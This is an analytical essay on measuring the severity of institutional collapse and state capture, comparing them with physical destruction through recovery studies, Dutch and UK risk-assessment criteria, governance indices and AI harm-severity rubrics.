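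This comparison is the best evidence that local institutions affect recovery from the same kind of physical damage, but it covers only two regions. The north-east was industrialising fast in those decades for reasons unrelated to the earthquake, and a synthetic control estimate of the earthquake's effect includes anything else that happened to the region afterwards. Irpinia also had weak institutions rather than none, since its courts were open and its payroll files were intact.

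Porcelli and Trezzi (2019) found that the effects of Italian earthquakes on output and jobs fade within about two years, and that rebuilding can even produce a net gain. This fits the first years in both of Barone and Mocetti's regions but would miss a divergence that takes twenty years to appear. After the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, employment fell by 27%, but five years later the effect was no longer statistically significant. The overall figure doesn't show that the mix of jobs had changed, with services recovering while manufacturing was still doing badly.

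Researchers have recently studied which institutions help places recover from earthquakes. Zampollo (2025) studied the Irpinia earthquake by comparing areas on either side of the border between Campania and Basilicata, two regions with very different institutional quality. Better institutions had no significant effect on how many people moved in total, but existing residents were less likely to leave where institutions and civic networks were stronger. Zampollo also found that general public-sector experience did not reduce economic losses after earthquakes, whereas task-specific skills substantially reduced the loss of jobs and firms. Peruzzi (2026), in *Banking Development and the Economic Impact of Natural Disasters*, linked stronger local banking systems to better recovery from Italian earthquakes between 2008 and 2022. A scorer estimating recovery time could therefore ask whether the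 people who know how to do the particular repair are still there, and whether firms that need loans can get them.

"Catastrophic Natural Disasters and Economic Growth" (2013), by Eduardo Cavallo, Sebastian Galiani, Ilan Noy and Juan Pantano, applied synthetic controls to disasters around the world. It also found that even the largest had no significant effect on output after allowing for revolutions. Before that adjustment, only the very largest disasters seemed to cause lasting losses, and that result came from two countries, Iran and Nicaragua, where revolutions had followed the earthquakes. In Iran, average income fell by almost half in the decade after 1979, partly because of the war with Iraq. Historians also describe the earthquake as one trigger of the revolution, so it may have caused lasting economic damage by contributing to the revolution.

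### When the factories are still standing

Russia's power stations, railways and steelworks were still standing in 1992, after the Soviet Union broke up, but its recorded output fell by about 40% between 1990 and 1998 and did not return to the 1990 level until around 2007. That period of about 17 years is roughly as long as the bombed cities in Davis and Weinstein's study took to recover their population.

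"Disorganization" (Olivier Blanchard and Michael Kremer, 1997) offers an explanation for the fall in output after Soviet central planning ended. Planners had told each factory whom to supply, and a factory often had only one source for each part. Once the planners lost their authority, a supplier could sell elsewhere or demand a better price, and few courts or long-standing business relationships existed to make it keep its promises. Suppose a tractor plant needs ten parts from ten suppliers. If each supplier delivers 95% of the time, all ten parts arrive about 60% of the time. If each delivers 90% of the time, all ten arrive only about 35% of the time. Output can therefore collapse even when every machine works and most suppliers deliver.

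The 40% still overstates the loss from institutional failure. Some Soviet factories made things that nobody would have bought at a market price, so part of their output was worth little. Managers had inflated their production figures under the old system, and new private firms hid theirs from the tax office. The Soviet economy was also in serious difficulty before 1991, so a baseline that assumed continued growth would overstate the loss.

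Tamara Men and colleagues estimated in the *BMJ* in 2003 that between 2.5 and 3 million more Russian adults died in middle age from 1992 to 2001 than would have died at the 1991 death rate. Hardly any of these deaths would appear in a count of people killed during the political collapse itself. But the estimate depends on the 1991 baseline, and Mikhail Gorbachev's campaign against alcohol had pushed death rates unusually low in the late 1980s. Jay Bhattacharya, Christina Gathmann and Grant Miller argued in 2013 that the end of the campaign explains a large share of the later rise. A scorer who attributes all 3 million deaths to institutional collapse is almost certainly including some that drinking would have caused anyway.

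Countries that left communism at about the same time recovered very differently. Poland regained its 1989 output by 1996, whereas Ukraine lost more than half of its output during the 1990s and still had not regained its 1990 level when Russia invaded in 2022. Both lost central planning, but Poland kept its borders, its currency and a functioning state, while Ukraine had to create a national government and a currency as its trade with the other Soviet republics collapsed. Poland also had better access to Western markets and the prospect of joining the European Union, and its creditors wrote off much of its debt.

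Venezuela is a more extreme case that combines capture with breakdown. Its economy shrank by about three-quarters between 2013 and 2021, without a war or natural disaster on that scale, and more than 7 million people left the country. The government had already taken control of the courts and the central bank. After the opposition won the 2015 assembly elections, the supreme court blocked the assembly's laws. The central bank printed money to cover the government's deficits until prices were rising by tens of thousands of per cent a year. Power cuts and empty hospitals followed. The government stayed in power throughout, and voters could not remove it even though it failed to provide basic services.

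Bad institutions were only part of the cause. The oil price more than halved from mid-2014, when Venezuela exported little else, and the United States restricted the country's borrowing in 2017 and its oil sales in 2019. In *The Collapse of Venezuela* (2025), the economist Francisco Rodríguez blames much of the collapse on a political struggle in which both sides were prepared to damage the economy to win, and he counts the sanctions as part of that struggle. Institutions still matter a great deal in his account, because courts and elections exist to stop political struggles from becoming that destructive. But he would attribute less of the loss to the government's capture of the courts than the government's opponents do.

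### Crises in many countries at once

Statistical studies of many countries avoid relying on one dramatic case. "Growth Dynamics: The Myth of Economic Recovery" (Cerra and Saxena, 2008) uses data from 190 countries to test whether output catches up after a crisis. It estimates each country's growth from its past growth and whether it recently had a crisis, then adds up the missing growth year by year. To make up the lost output, a country has to grow unusually fast after the crisis, because returning to its normal rate leaves the gap permanently open.

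Ten years after a banking crisis, a currency crisis or a deterioration in political governance, countries had regained less than one percentage point of the output they had lost. The lasting losses ranged from about 4% to 16% of output, depending on the type of crisis. Recovery was stronger after civil wars, when output first fell by about 6% and countries later regained half of that loss.

The finding that economies did not rebound after financial and political crises still holds, but the contrast with physical destruction was based on faulty data. Civil wars, the only shock studied that destroys buildings, had also appeared to be the only one followed by a rebound, which seemed to strongly support the common belief. In a comment published in 2012, Hannes Mueller showed that the civil war result depended on errors in the data, and after correcting them he found a much larger lasting loss.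 Civil wars would be a poor test of recovery from physical destruction in any case, because they wreck governments as well as buildings.

"Democracy Does Cause Growth" (2019), by Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and James Robinson, gives the best-known estimate of democracy's effect on income. It covers 175 countries from 1960 to 2010 and estimates that 25 years after a country becomes democratic, its income per person is about 20% higher than it would otherwise have been, which is about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year. Countries often become democratic during a recession, and growth after a recession may just be a rebound, so the paper compares countries with similar recent histories of growth.

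The study only partly supports scoring the loss of democracy as a 20% loss of income over 25 years, because it contains more moves towards democracy than away from it and its main model assumes that the two have equal and opposite effects. A new dictator could do more harm than an established one, or less if he inherits competent ministries.

The cases in "Populist Leaders and the Economy" (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2023) are closer to the minister's takeover. The paper identified 51 populist presidents and prime ministers between 1900 and 2020 and compared their countries with synthetic controls. After 15 years, income per person was about 10% lower than in the synthetic controls, and courts and the press had usually lost some of their independence. Trade barriers and unstable budgets also contributed to the lower income, so the share due to institutional damage is unknown.

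All of this work measures income or population, but institutions can take a different amount of time to recover. Chile's armed forces seized power in 1973. By the end of the 1980s the economy was well above its level before the coup, but Chileans did not elect another president until December 1989, so presidential elections took 16 years to recover.

### When upheaval helps

In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), the economist Mancur Olson argued that when a country stays stable and peaceful for a long time, trade associations, unions and professional bodies slowly gain enough power to win favours for their members and block changes that would make everyone else richer. Dictatorship, defeat and foreign occupation broke up such groups in Germany and Japan, while most of Britain's survived. Olson thought this helped explain why Germany and Japan grew faster than Britain after the Second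 World War.

Olson's theory is plausible but hard to separate from Mill's simpler one, that a country that has lost much of its capital grows quickly while replacing it. Olson's theory also explains little about recovery from the loss of courts or tax offices. American occupation officials governed Japan largely through its existing ministries. The interest groups that Olson worried about lost power while civil servants kept their jobs, so Japan is a poor example of recovery from state failure.

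Somalia lost its central government in 1991. "Better Off Stateless" (Leeson, 2007) compares living standards before and after. Of 18 indicators, 14 were better in 2000–2005 than in 1985–1990. Life expectancy had risen and infant mortality had fallen, though school enrolment and adult literacy were worse. Leeson argues that conditions improved because the dictator Siad Barre had run the state mainly to rob and terrorise people, and because clan elders and customary law could do some of a government's useful work.

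Leeson's comparison of Somalia before and after its government collapsed supports the point that people lose little when a corrupt enough government falls, but it is much weaker evidence about recovery. Medicine and mobile phones improved life across Africa in those years, so Somalia might have gained more under a mediocre government than under none. The comparison also leaves out 1991 and 1992, when war and famine killed more than 200,000 people, and a severity score has to include those years.

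Some institutions have recovered very quickly. In June 1948, three years after the war in Europe ended, industrial output in the American and British zones of Germany was about half its 1936 level. Shops were half empty because sellers did not want the old money. That month the occupying powers introduced a new currency, and the German administration lifted most price controls. By December output had reached 78% of the 1936 level, although the number of factories had hardly changed. Some of the increase was probably production that firms had previously hidden or bartered, and American aid was also arriving. Even so, a failed institution had been holding back an economy whose physical capital was largely usable, and replacing that institution had an effect within months.

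Estonia declared independence from the Soviet Union in August 1991. By the following September it had its own currency, a new constitution and an elected parliament. Its output still fell by about a third before growth returned, so its institutions recovered much sooner than its economy. Somaliland, in the north of Somalia, built a government through a series of clan conferences in the early 1990s, with little foreign aid and no international recognition at the time. In each of these places, people agreed on who had the authority to rebuild. That agreement came from military occupation in Germany, memories of earlier independence in Estonia and respect for elders in Somaliland. The intact city with two rival mayors has no such agreement, so nobody there can issue a currency or appoint a judge that both sides would accept.

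Outside help makes the postwar recoveries of Germany and Japan harder to interpret. The United States gave Germany about $4 billion and Japan about $2 billion between 1946 and 1952, along with protection from attack and, later, access to its markets. The money was modest compared with what the two countries invested themselves. J. Bradford DeLong and Barry Eichengreen argue that Marshall Plan aid in western Europe mattered mostly because its conditions pushed governments towards stable budgets and open trade. If they are right, part of the help the recipients got was institutional.

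### Why there is no simple rule

The evidence can't support specific recovery times, such as 15 years for physical destruction and 30 years for institutional collapse.

Miguel and Roland point out that countries that recover well, like Japan and Vietnam, keep the statistics that researchers need, while Somalia and the Democratic Republic of Congo do not. Suppose war damages 20 countries. Twelve keep a working government and permanently lose 2% of their income, while the other eight lose their government and 30% of their income. If only the first twelve publish figures, a researcher will report an average loss of 2%. The true average is (12 × 2 + 8 × 30) ÷ 20, or 13.2%. Leaving out the other eight makes destruction look less harmful than it is and hides the worst institutional failures.

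The opposite error comes from how people choose cases of collapse. Kemp and colleagues' definition requires an enduring loss, so a failure that people repair quickly doesn't count. South Korea's martial law ended in six hours and appears in no study of failed states. Researchers who include only lasting failures will overestimate how long failures usually last.

Economic decline can also bring down a government, and the decline then looks like a result of the government's fall. The baseline has to include the decline that would have happened anyway, but no one knows how large that was in the Soviet Union or Venezuela. Earthquakes don't depend on the state of the economy, so reverse causation is less of a worry, and the evidence on physical destruction is better in quality as well as more encouraging.

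Few events involve only physical destruction or only institutional collapse. Germany was bombed and also lost its government, and Somalia's government collapsed amid a war. The clearest pattern in the evidence is that physical damage does the most lasting harm where institutions are weak or where it helps to overthrow them. Perhaps a dozen good cases show how long institutions take to recover when everything else is intact, and the times range from a few months to several decades. For a scenario like the intact city, that range represents the evidence better than an average would.

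### From one country to the whole world

Nearly every recovery described here had help from places that had not failed. Hamburg and Hiroshima could draw food, money and builders from national economies that still functioned. Germany and Japan had help from the United States. Poland and Estonia could trade with western Europe and copy its institutions, and several million Venezuelans moved abroad and sent money home. An event that stopped courts and payments in every country at once would also remove this help.

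RAND studied the same problem for nuclear war. In *Economic Recovery*, Hirshleifer (1965) expected a period of hardship after an attack but saw no reason in history to be pessimistic about eventual recovery. His evidence came mostly from single cities and defeated countries whose surroundings had survived. He had been more cautious in an earlier paper, *Some Thoughts on the Social Structure After a Bombing Disaster*, where he suspected that the social and political consequences of very heavy bombing might outweigh the material ones, because surviving resources could go unused or fall into the wrong hands. This earlier view seems the better guide to a global failure of institutions, where plenty of resources would survive but there would be no agreement on who controlled them.

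Countries are more likely to fail together if they rely on the same systems. Suppose ten countries could each restore a neighbour's payment system, and each has a 10% chance of losing its own in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is one in ten billion. If all ten rely on the same AI system, and a single fault in it would bring them all down, the chance is 10%. National histories mostly resemble the first case. A scorer who applies Estonia's recovery time to the second case is assuming help from neighbours whose own systems would also have failed.

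The nearest historical example of a joint failure is from the eastern Mediterranean around 1200 BC, when several connected kingdoms fell within a few decades. In Greece, the palaces that kept written accounts disappeared, and Greeks did not write again for about four centuries. Invaders or rebels burned many of the palaces, so this was not a purely institutional failure. A loss that deep should be far less likely today, because billions of people can read and many libraries hold copies of the law, while only a small class of scribes had ever known the Greek palace script. Egypt survived the same crisis much weakened but kept its writing and its kings, so connected states do not always fail together.

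Permanent global capture has no precedent. Outsiders have often helped end a country's dictatorship by defeating it in war, sheltering its exiles or showing that people elsewhere lived better. A global dictatorship would face no outsiders, so the average length of past dictatorships is a poor estimate of how long it would last, and probably too short.

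## How to measure institutional damage

The Dutch and British governments already grade damage to institutions in the same assessments that cover floods and pandemics. The Dutch method is easier to examine because its guidelines include the tables used to convert a scenario into a grade.

### The Dutch criteria

The National Network of Safety and Security Analysts (Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid), built around seven research institutes and intelligence services, assesses national risks for the Netherlands. For the *National Risk Assessment of the Kingdom of the Netherlands 2022*, the network had experts grade more than 60 scenarios using its Dutch-language guidelines, the *Leidraad risicobeoordeling Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022). These guidelines appear to be current, since the Dutch government's *Internationale veiligheidsstrategie 2026-2030* (2026) keeps the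 2022 assessment in its framework for national security.

The guidelines divide national security into six interests: territorial security, physical safety, economic security, ecological security, social and political stability, and the international legal order. Scorers assess them using 18 criteria. Damage to institutions falls mostly under the three criteria for social and political stability. In English, RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, calls these three "disruption of daily life", "violation of the democratic constitutional system" and "societal impact".

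Every criterion has five classes. For deaths and costs, each class starts at ten times the level of the one before. The analysts consider society disrupted once the impact on an interest reaches class C.

| Class | Deaths | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| A, limited | Fewer than 10 | Under €50 million |
| B, substantial | 10 to 100 | Under €500 million |
| C, serious | 100 to 1,000 | Under €5 billion |
| D, very serious | 1,000 to 10,000 | Under €50 billion |
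| E, catastrophic | More than 10,000 | Over €50 billion |

These boundaries imply a constant rate of €5 million per death. Daily life and democracy have no comparable unit, so the guidelines use indicators to define their classes.

Disruption of daily life has six indicators. People can't attend school, can't work, can't use facilities such as clinics and sports halls, can't rely on their social network or help others, can't communicate or follow the news, or can't buy necessities because shops are closed. The scorer grades each indicator by the number of people affected and the duration:

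| Duration | Under 10,000 people | Under 100,000 | Under 1 million | Over 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 days | Limited | Limited | Limited | Moderate |
| 3 days to 1 week | Limited | Limited | Moderate | Moderate |
| 1 week to 1 month | Limited | Moderate | Moderate | Considerable |
| 1 month or longer | Moderate | Moderate | Considerable | Considerable |

The overall grade is limited if no indicator is worse than limited, considerable if at least half of the indicators that apply are considerable, and moderate otherwise. The class then depends on how many indicators apply:

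| Overall grade | 1 or 2 indicators | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | A | B | C |
| Moderate | B | C | D |
| Considerable | C | D | E |

There is one exception: if four indicators apply and all are considerable, the class is E instead of D.

Suppose the city is physically intact but loses its payroll files, which closes schools to 150,000 pupils, leaves 40,000 public employees unable to work, and shuts clinics and sports halls that 600,000 people use. If staff restore the files after three weeks, all three indicators are moderate and the class is C. If they take five weeks, the schooling and facilities indicators rise to considerable, and because those are two of the three indicators, the class rises to D.

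If the damage lasts five years, the class is still D, because the longest duration band is "one month or longer". This cutoff suits blockades and power cuts, which rarely last longer than a few weeks, but makes the criterion a poor guide to damage that may last for years. The criterion also has no indicator for unpaid pensions or unenforceable contracts.

### Grading damage to democracy

The second criterion, violation of the democratic constitutional system, comes closest to measuring institutional damage. Its five indicators are political representation, public administration, public order and security, an independent judiciary, and constitutional rights and freedoms. Scorers count only structural harm and grade it as limited or considerable by matching it to descriptions. For example, harm to the judiciary is considerable if it affects a large share of judges, if many members of parliament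 make decisions that conflict with the separation of powers, or if large groups of people set up their own courts. The criterion can therefore cover both the capture and the breakdown of institutions.

The classes follow the same pattern as those for daily life. In the interior minister's takeover, removing judges and deleting 400,000 voters probably does considerable harm to the judiciary and to rights. The rigged election does considerable harm to representation, while control over a few hundred clerks does limited harm to public administration. The harm is considerable on three of the four indicators, so the takeover is in class D.

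Other scorers could reach very different results. Someone who thinks the harm to public administration is considerable too would choose class E, because the exception for four considerable indicators also applies here. Someone who sees only limited harm to the courts and rights would start at A and move up to B, because limited harm that lasts more than six months raises the class by one. In that case the takeover would not count as disrupting society.

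The six-month rule applies only to limited harm. A takeover with considerable harm gets the same class whether it lasts one year or fifty, so persistence hardly affects the score. The calculation also doesn't directly include the number of people affected. This omission matters little for a national government but would matter for a city.

Some descriptions also set a low threshold. Harm to the judiciary is considerable if a significant part of parliament makes statements questioning the judges' functioning. Taken literally, this description could put a long quarrel between a large party and the courts in class C, the same class as several hundred deaths, even if there were no other damage.

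For the third criterion, societal impact, scorers use only descriptions of emotions, behaviour and social consequences. These range from public indignation in class A to large-scale hostility with a series of violent incidents or political murders in class E. If emotions and behaviour point to different classes, scorers use the class that matches the behaviour. A quiet takeover would probably score low because few people would know about it or act on their anger.

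The guidelines explain baselines with the example of riots that follow a police shooting, where the shooting triggered the riots but long-standing discrimination caused them. The scorer should ask whether the shooting and the riots changed relations between groups for the long term, and give class A or no score to unrest that has no lasting effect.

The guidelines also assign many harms to only one criterion each. Riot damage belongs under costs, illness that keeps people at home under physical safety, and restrictions on movement under daily life rather than constitutional rights. A scale for AI events could use these rules with few changes.

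### When the damage is slow

The United Kingdom's 2026 risk register covers 95 risks, including linked scenarios. The government has added an entry for threats to democracy and potential interference, and another for significant disruption to the criminal justice system. A failure that stops criminal trials fits fairly easily under essential services, one of the register's seven impact dimensions. A rigged election that leaves services, the economy and public calm intact would need a high score under security or international order to rank as severe.

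The reasonable worst-case scenario is also harder to choose for an election than for a flood. For river flooding, planners assume an event that lasts two weeks in a large urban area and cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. They can check this against past floods, but they have no comparable record of AI-assisted election fraud. Officials might also hesitate to publish a scenario in which one of their own ministers is responsible. The official guide to the register covers attempts to undermine democracy in its discussion of threats from hostile states.

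The register's scale does not grade slow damage, including the evolving impact of AI. The UK government assesses that damage in its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which covers 26 medium- and long-term risks in seven themes. According to a government statement in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, scenarios in which people lose control of AI are in a third document, the AI risk register of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

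The Dutch assessment has a similar gap. It describes "latent threats", which do little harm at first but could do a great deal in ten to twenty years, often after a tipping point. The analysts discussed these threats in words but did not grade them. They did grade several scenarios of foreign subversion and organised crime, including influence operations by Russia and China, but put none above class C, while flooding from the sea and a new pandemic both reached the catastrophic level.

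Suppose one government dismisses 60 judges in a single night, while another forces out one judge a month for five years. Both courts end up with the same number of judges loyal to the government, but only the first case gets a severity grade that a planner can compare with a flood's. The planner could therefore spend too little on preventing the second. The difference in grading also gives a minister who wants more power a reason to remove judges gradually.

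The second case is harder to notice. *Tegen democratische erosie*, a Dutch report by Van Wessel, van Paassen and van Lit, explains that democracy tends to erode in small steps, within existing legal procedures and under elected leaders. Each change may look harmless, and people often see only afterwards how the changes worked together.

Scorers can use functional loss to compare slow and sudden damage on the same scale. If the courts in a city of a million people lose 5 percentage points of their capacity every year for ten years, the shortfall grows from 5% in the first year to 50% in the tenth. The yearly shortfalls add up to 275%, or 2.75 million person-years. A sudden loss of half the courts' capacity for five and a half years gives the same total. But the slow loss is still growing at the end of the tenth year, so the scorer should also report how large the shortfall is by then and how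 fast it is growing.

The UK government partly addresses this problem by requiring the officials responsible for each risk to show how chronic risks interact with acute events and make them worse. A scorer could grade the same cyberattack twice, once in a country with healthy institutions and once in a country with weakened ones, and attribute the difference in severity to the earlier decline. This would work for institutional breakdown but might miss capture, because a captured state with excellent emergency services could score the same as a healthy one.

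### Six functions to observe

Both governments rely heavily on expert judgement. Scorers can make that judgement easier to check by agreeing beforehand on which functions to observe. Six functions cover most of what people in the intact city and the minister's country have lost. Each function needs one measure for breakdown and another for capture.

| Function | Does it still work? | Does it still answer to the public? |
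|---|---|---|
| Public order | Share of emergency calls that police reach within the usual time | Share of serious complaints against police that an outside body investigates fully |
| Courts | Share of judgments that officials enforce within 90 days | Share of rulings against the government that it obeys by the deadline |
| Transfer of power | Whether defeated leaders leave office on the legal date | Share of local vote counts that outsiders can match to the published total |
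| Payments and tax | Share of pensions and public wages that arrive on the due date; share of tax due that the state collects | Share of stopped payments that people can appeal to an independent body |
| Essential services | Person-days without water, electricity or emergency care | Whether officials cut off districts that voted against the government |
| Reliable public information | Share of official statistics that appear on schedule | Difference between official figures and independent estimates |

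To find the share of a function lost, the scorer compares each measure with the baseline:

share lost = (baseline − observed) ÷ baseline

If 98% of a city's 200,000 pensions would normally arrive on time but only 49% do, the pension system has lost half its function. Three months at that level is a functional loss of 0.5 × 200,000 × 0.25, or 25,000 person-years. Measures where a higher number is worse, such as days without water, need a different calculation.

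Official statistics can improve because an institution is failing. When people give up on the police, they report fewer burglaries, and the official crime rate drops. Death certificates track murder better than police reports do, if doctors still complete them honestly. A court can shorten its waiting list by refusing new cases, so the scorer should count cases filed as well as cases closed.

The transfer of power is the hardest function to observe because national elections may be four or five years apart. Between elections, a scorer can check the electoral register. Suppose 5% of eligible adults are normally missing from it. In the minister's country of 12 million adults, deleting 400,000 registered adults raises the missing share to about 8.3%. In a random sample of 1,000 eligible adults, about 83 would then be missing instead of 50, far more than chance would plausibly explain. The check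 works only if the auditors choose the sample themselves and can see the real register.

Official records become less reliable as institutions are more fully captured. In 2007, Argentina's government interfered with the national statistics office. The office kept publishing inflation figures, mostly below 10% a year, while the economist Alberto Cavallo estimated a rate of more than 20% from prices on supermarket websites. A scorer who checked only whether the statistics appeared on schedule would have missed the interference.

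Information from outside the state can help measure institutional damage. In a 2022 paper, Luis Martínez compared official growth figures with satellite measurements of light at night and estimated that autocracies exaggerate their yearly growth by about a third. Banks can often confirm whether pensions arrived, and hospitals know when the power failed. But satellites can't show whether a judge was free to rule against a minister, so some measures of capture still depend on people who know the country well.

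### Expert ratings of democracy and governance

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, collects this kind of knowledge. It asks several thousand experts about nearly 180 present-day countries. For example, it asks how often the government complies with important high court decisions that it disagrees with, and the possible answers range from never to always.

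V-Dem aims to have at least five experts answer each question for each country, though it sometimes has fewer. One expert's "usually" may be another's "about half the time", so V-Dem uses a statistical model to estimate how strict and how reliable each expert is. To compare their standards, it asks some experts to rate several countries and short descriptions of invented ones. It publishes an uncertainty range with every score.

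That range can make damage from a single event hard to detect. If a country's score falls from 0.80 to 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each score could plausibly be 0.07 higher or lower, the fall may reflect disagreement among experts rather than a change in the country. A fall from 0.80 to 0.40 is much harder to explain that way. The index is therefore better at detecting a large takeover than the first few steps towards one.

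The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators combine ratings from dozens of surveys, companies and research groups. They cover more than 200 countries and territories, with margins of error, on six topics: voice and accountability, political stability, government effectiveness, regulatory quality, the rule of law and control of corruption. V-Dem is one of their sources, so agreement between the two indices is weaker evidence than agreement between independent indices would be.

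For most of the history of the World Bank's governance indicators, its researchers set the global average score to zero every year. Scores calculated this way show whether a country has declined relative to others, but not whether all countries have declined equally. If an AI system damaged courts everywhere by the same amount, no country's score would change.

Both indices come out too late to help anyone stop a takeover like the minister's, which took only eight months. V-Dem usually publishes in March and covers the previous calendar year, so a takeover that begins in January first appears about 14 months later. The World Bank usually takes at least half a year longer. The indices can still help to set a baseline before a takeover and to score it afterwards.

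These indices also miss many breakdowns. Neither would show that one city's land register had become unreadable. Ratings of government can also reflect how the economy is doing. Marcus Kurtz and Andrew Schrank argued in 2007 that recent growth may improve raters' opinions of a government's effectiveness, although the World Bank's researchers disputed this. If Kurtz and Schrank are right, a captured state with a booming economy would score better than it should.

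### The dispute over democratic decline

V-Dem has reported a global decline in democracy for several years. In "Measuring Democratic Backsliding" (2024), the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked for the same decline in more objective evidence, such as how often ruling parties lose elections and whether leaders respect term limits. They found little sign of a global decline over the previous decade.

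One possible explanation, Little and Meng suggested, is that experts have become stricter. An expert who reads constant news about the death of democracy might give a 2 to behaviour that would have earned a 3 ten years ago. They did not claim to have proved this, and they accepted that leaders might be weakening democracy in ways their measures missed.

Carl Henrik Knutsen and colleagues, many of them from V-Dem, replied that facts of this kind cover only part of democracy and that the V-Dem data contain little evidence of growing bias. Michael Miller argued that Little and Meng's measures work badly within democracies, where backsliding begins. A third reply, by Olivier Bergeron-Boutin, John Carey, Gretchen Helmke and Eli Rau, used 19 rounds of surveys about American democracy. Experts who had rated countries for V-Dem were no more pessimistic than other experts, and neither were those who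 often discussed the state of democracy on Twitter. These results are reassuring, but they cover only one country and can't rule out a change in standards that all the experts share.

A simple count of elections can miss institutional damage, as it would in Hungary. In 2014, after changing the electoral law and redrawing the districts, the ruling party won two-thirds of the seats in parliament with about 45% of the vote. The election took place on time, several parties competed, and governments often win re-election. To see any damage, a scorer would have to know about the new rules and judge how unfair they were.

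Growing pessimism among experts also doesn't explain V-Dem's ratings very well. Its 2025 report counted 45 countries moving towards autocracy and 19 towards democracy. If the experts had only become more pessimistic, they should have marked down nearly every country, although a small change in standards could still account for some of the 45.

The headline figures depend on judgements about a few large countries. The same report estimated that 72% of the world's people lived in autocracies. India, which V-Dem classifies as an autocracy, has about 18% of the world's population, so reclassifying it as a democracy would reduce the figure to about 54%. Neither number is much use for judging the severity of an event in a single country.

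The replies make a convincing case that Little and Meng's facts are too narrow to show that democracy is holding up, but Little and Meng's warning about changing standards still applies to scoring AI events. Experts who expect AI to damage elections may become quicker to see damage. A scorer can reduce this risk by asking the same experts to rate the years before and after the event in one session, along with a few invented countries whose descriptions never change. If the experts rate those countries lower than they did last year, their standards have become stricter.

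### When trust and services point in different directions

Trust surveys use answers from ordinary people instead of experts and can be much faster than the indices. Their main problem is that they measure opinions about institutions, which may have little to do with how well the institutions work.

Public trust in an institution can fall sharply while the institution keeps functioning. Pew Research Center surveys show that 77% of Americans trusted the federal government to do what is right most of the time or always in 1964, but only 22% did in 2024. The government paid Social Security pensions throughout those sixty years. A scorer who used trust to measure function would have wrongly concluded that the federal government had lost about 70% of its function.

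The decline in trust still matters, because distrust of the government and the vote count was part of the reason a crowd stormed the US Capitol in January 2021 to stop a transfer of power. But most of the decline had happened by 1980, so trust surveys would have been a poor guide to when such an attack would come. Trust also depends on party loyalty, since Republicans and Democrats each tend to trust the government more when a president from their own party is in office.

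Distrust can inflate a score. The Dutch guidelines state that a lack of trust among a substantial part of the population can damage political representation, public administration, public order and the judiciary. If a scorer records limited harm to all four because of one general fall in trust, the class is B, and it rises to C after six months. Society would then count as disrupted even if every court and office worked normally. The definition of damage as a structural obstacle to functioning should prevent this, if the scorer checks what the distrust has stopped.

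Behaviour is usually the best check on reported distrust. Courts still function if people who say they distrust them continue to bring cases and obey judgments, but they have lost function if people stop filing cases and hire men to collect their debts. Tax payments and voter turnout can also serve as checks, though turnout depends partly on how close people expect the election to be.

Surveys can overstate trust in a captured state because people may be afraid to answer honestly. A list experiment partly hides individual answers. Half the respondents see three harmless statements and say how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half see the same three and a sensitive one, such as a statement of support for the government. If the first group agrees with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 2.1, about 60% of people agree with the sensitive statement.

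Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used list experiments to measure support for the Communist Party in China. More than 90% of respondents expressed support when asked directly, but the list experiments put support at between 50% and 70%. Some people may have hidden their views even then, so the true figure could be lower.

Damage is easier to miss when services keep running but accountability disappears, because the usual figures all look normal. Even a survey of public trust might show a rise. Suppose complaints about wrongly stopped pensions fall from 2,000 a year to 50. The pension agency may have become more careful, or people may have learned that complaining is useless or dangerous. To find out which, the scorer needs to know how many payments the agency stopped, how many people appealed, and how often an independent judge ruled in their favour. If nobody outside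 the government can get those figures any more, the scorer should record that loss of access as damage in itself.

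## Severity scales designed for AI

The Dutch and British governments designed their scales mainly for emergencies such as floods and epidemics. AI researchers have written scales that have to cover everything from an offensive chatbot to human extinction. The most detailed is a rubric from a study of 272 experts. It has a column for democracy, but it matches each level of harm to democracy with a death toll, and the two may not be equally bad. A chart from Apollo Research avoids that problem because it measures every harm in dollars, but as a result it misses most institutional damage.

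### A rubric with ten kinds of harm

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts graded 24 risks from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), using a rubric the researchers adapted from two earlier works. The first, the AI Harm Framework from the Georgetown research centre CSET, separates tangible harms that an observer can verify, such as injuries, from intangible ones, such as damage to privacy or democratic norms. The second is a set of harm severity scales that Simon Mylius, now at the research group MIT FutureTech, published in 2024.

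Five of the ten columns cover harm to people's bodies, infrastructure, property, finances and the environment. The other five cover toxic content, unequal treatment of groups, rights, democratic norms and privacy. Four of the ten matter most for comparing physical and institutional damage:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Infrastructure | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Brief local outage | Slight irregularities |
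| 2, minor | Severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | City-wide power cut | Election interference |
| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Hospitals unable to function | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4, severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Several cities without power | Breakdown of democratic institutions and authoritarian takeover |
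| 5, catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Several countries without power | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

The interior minister's capture of the state fits "authoritarian takeover", so it gets a 4 for democratic norms. It probably also gets a 4 for human rights, because the purge of the electoral register affected 400,000 people. The scale works much better here than the American state laws, which don't count the takeover at all.

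In the level 5 phrase "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in", the word "global" may apply to both outcomes or only to the first. If the minister's hold on his country became permanent, careful scorers would therefore disagree on whether to rate it 4 or 5.

The intact city, where records are unreadable and two people claim to be mayor, is harder to place. No column covers courts, policing or pensions. The examples under infrastructure are mostly traffic, power, the internet and hospitals, and a citywide power cut gets only a 2. The dispute over the mayor might count as a breakdown of democratic institutions, but level 4 pairs that breakdown with an authoritarian takeover, which hasn't happened here. Four months of unpaid pensions for 150,000 people, at $1,000 a month each, would total $600 million, a 4 for financial loss whether or not the courts were working.

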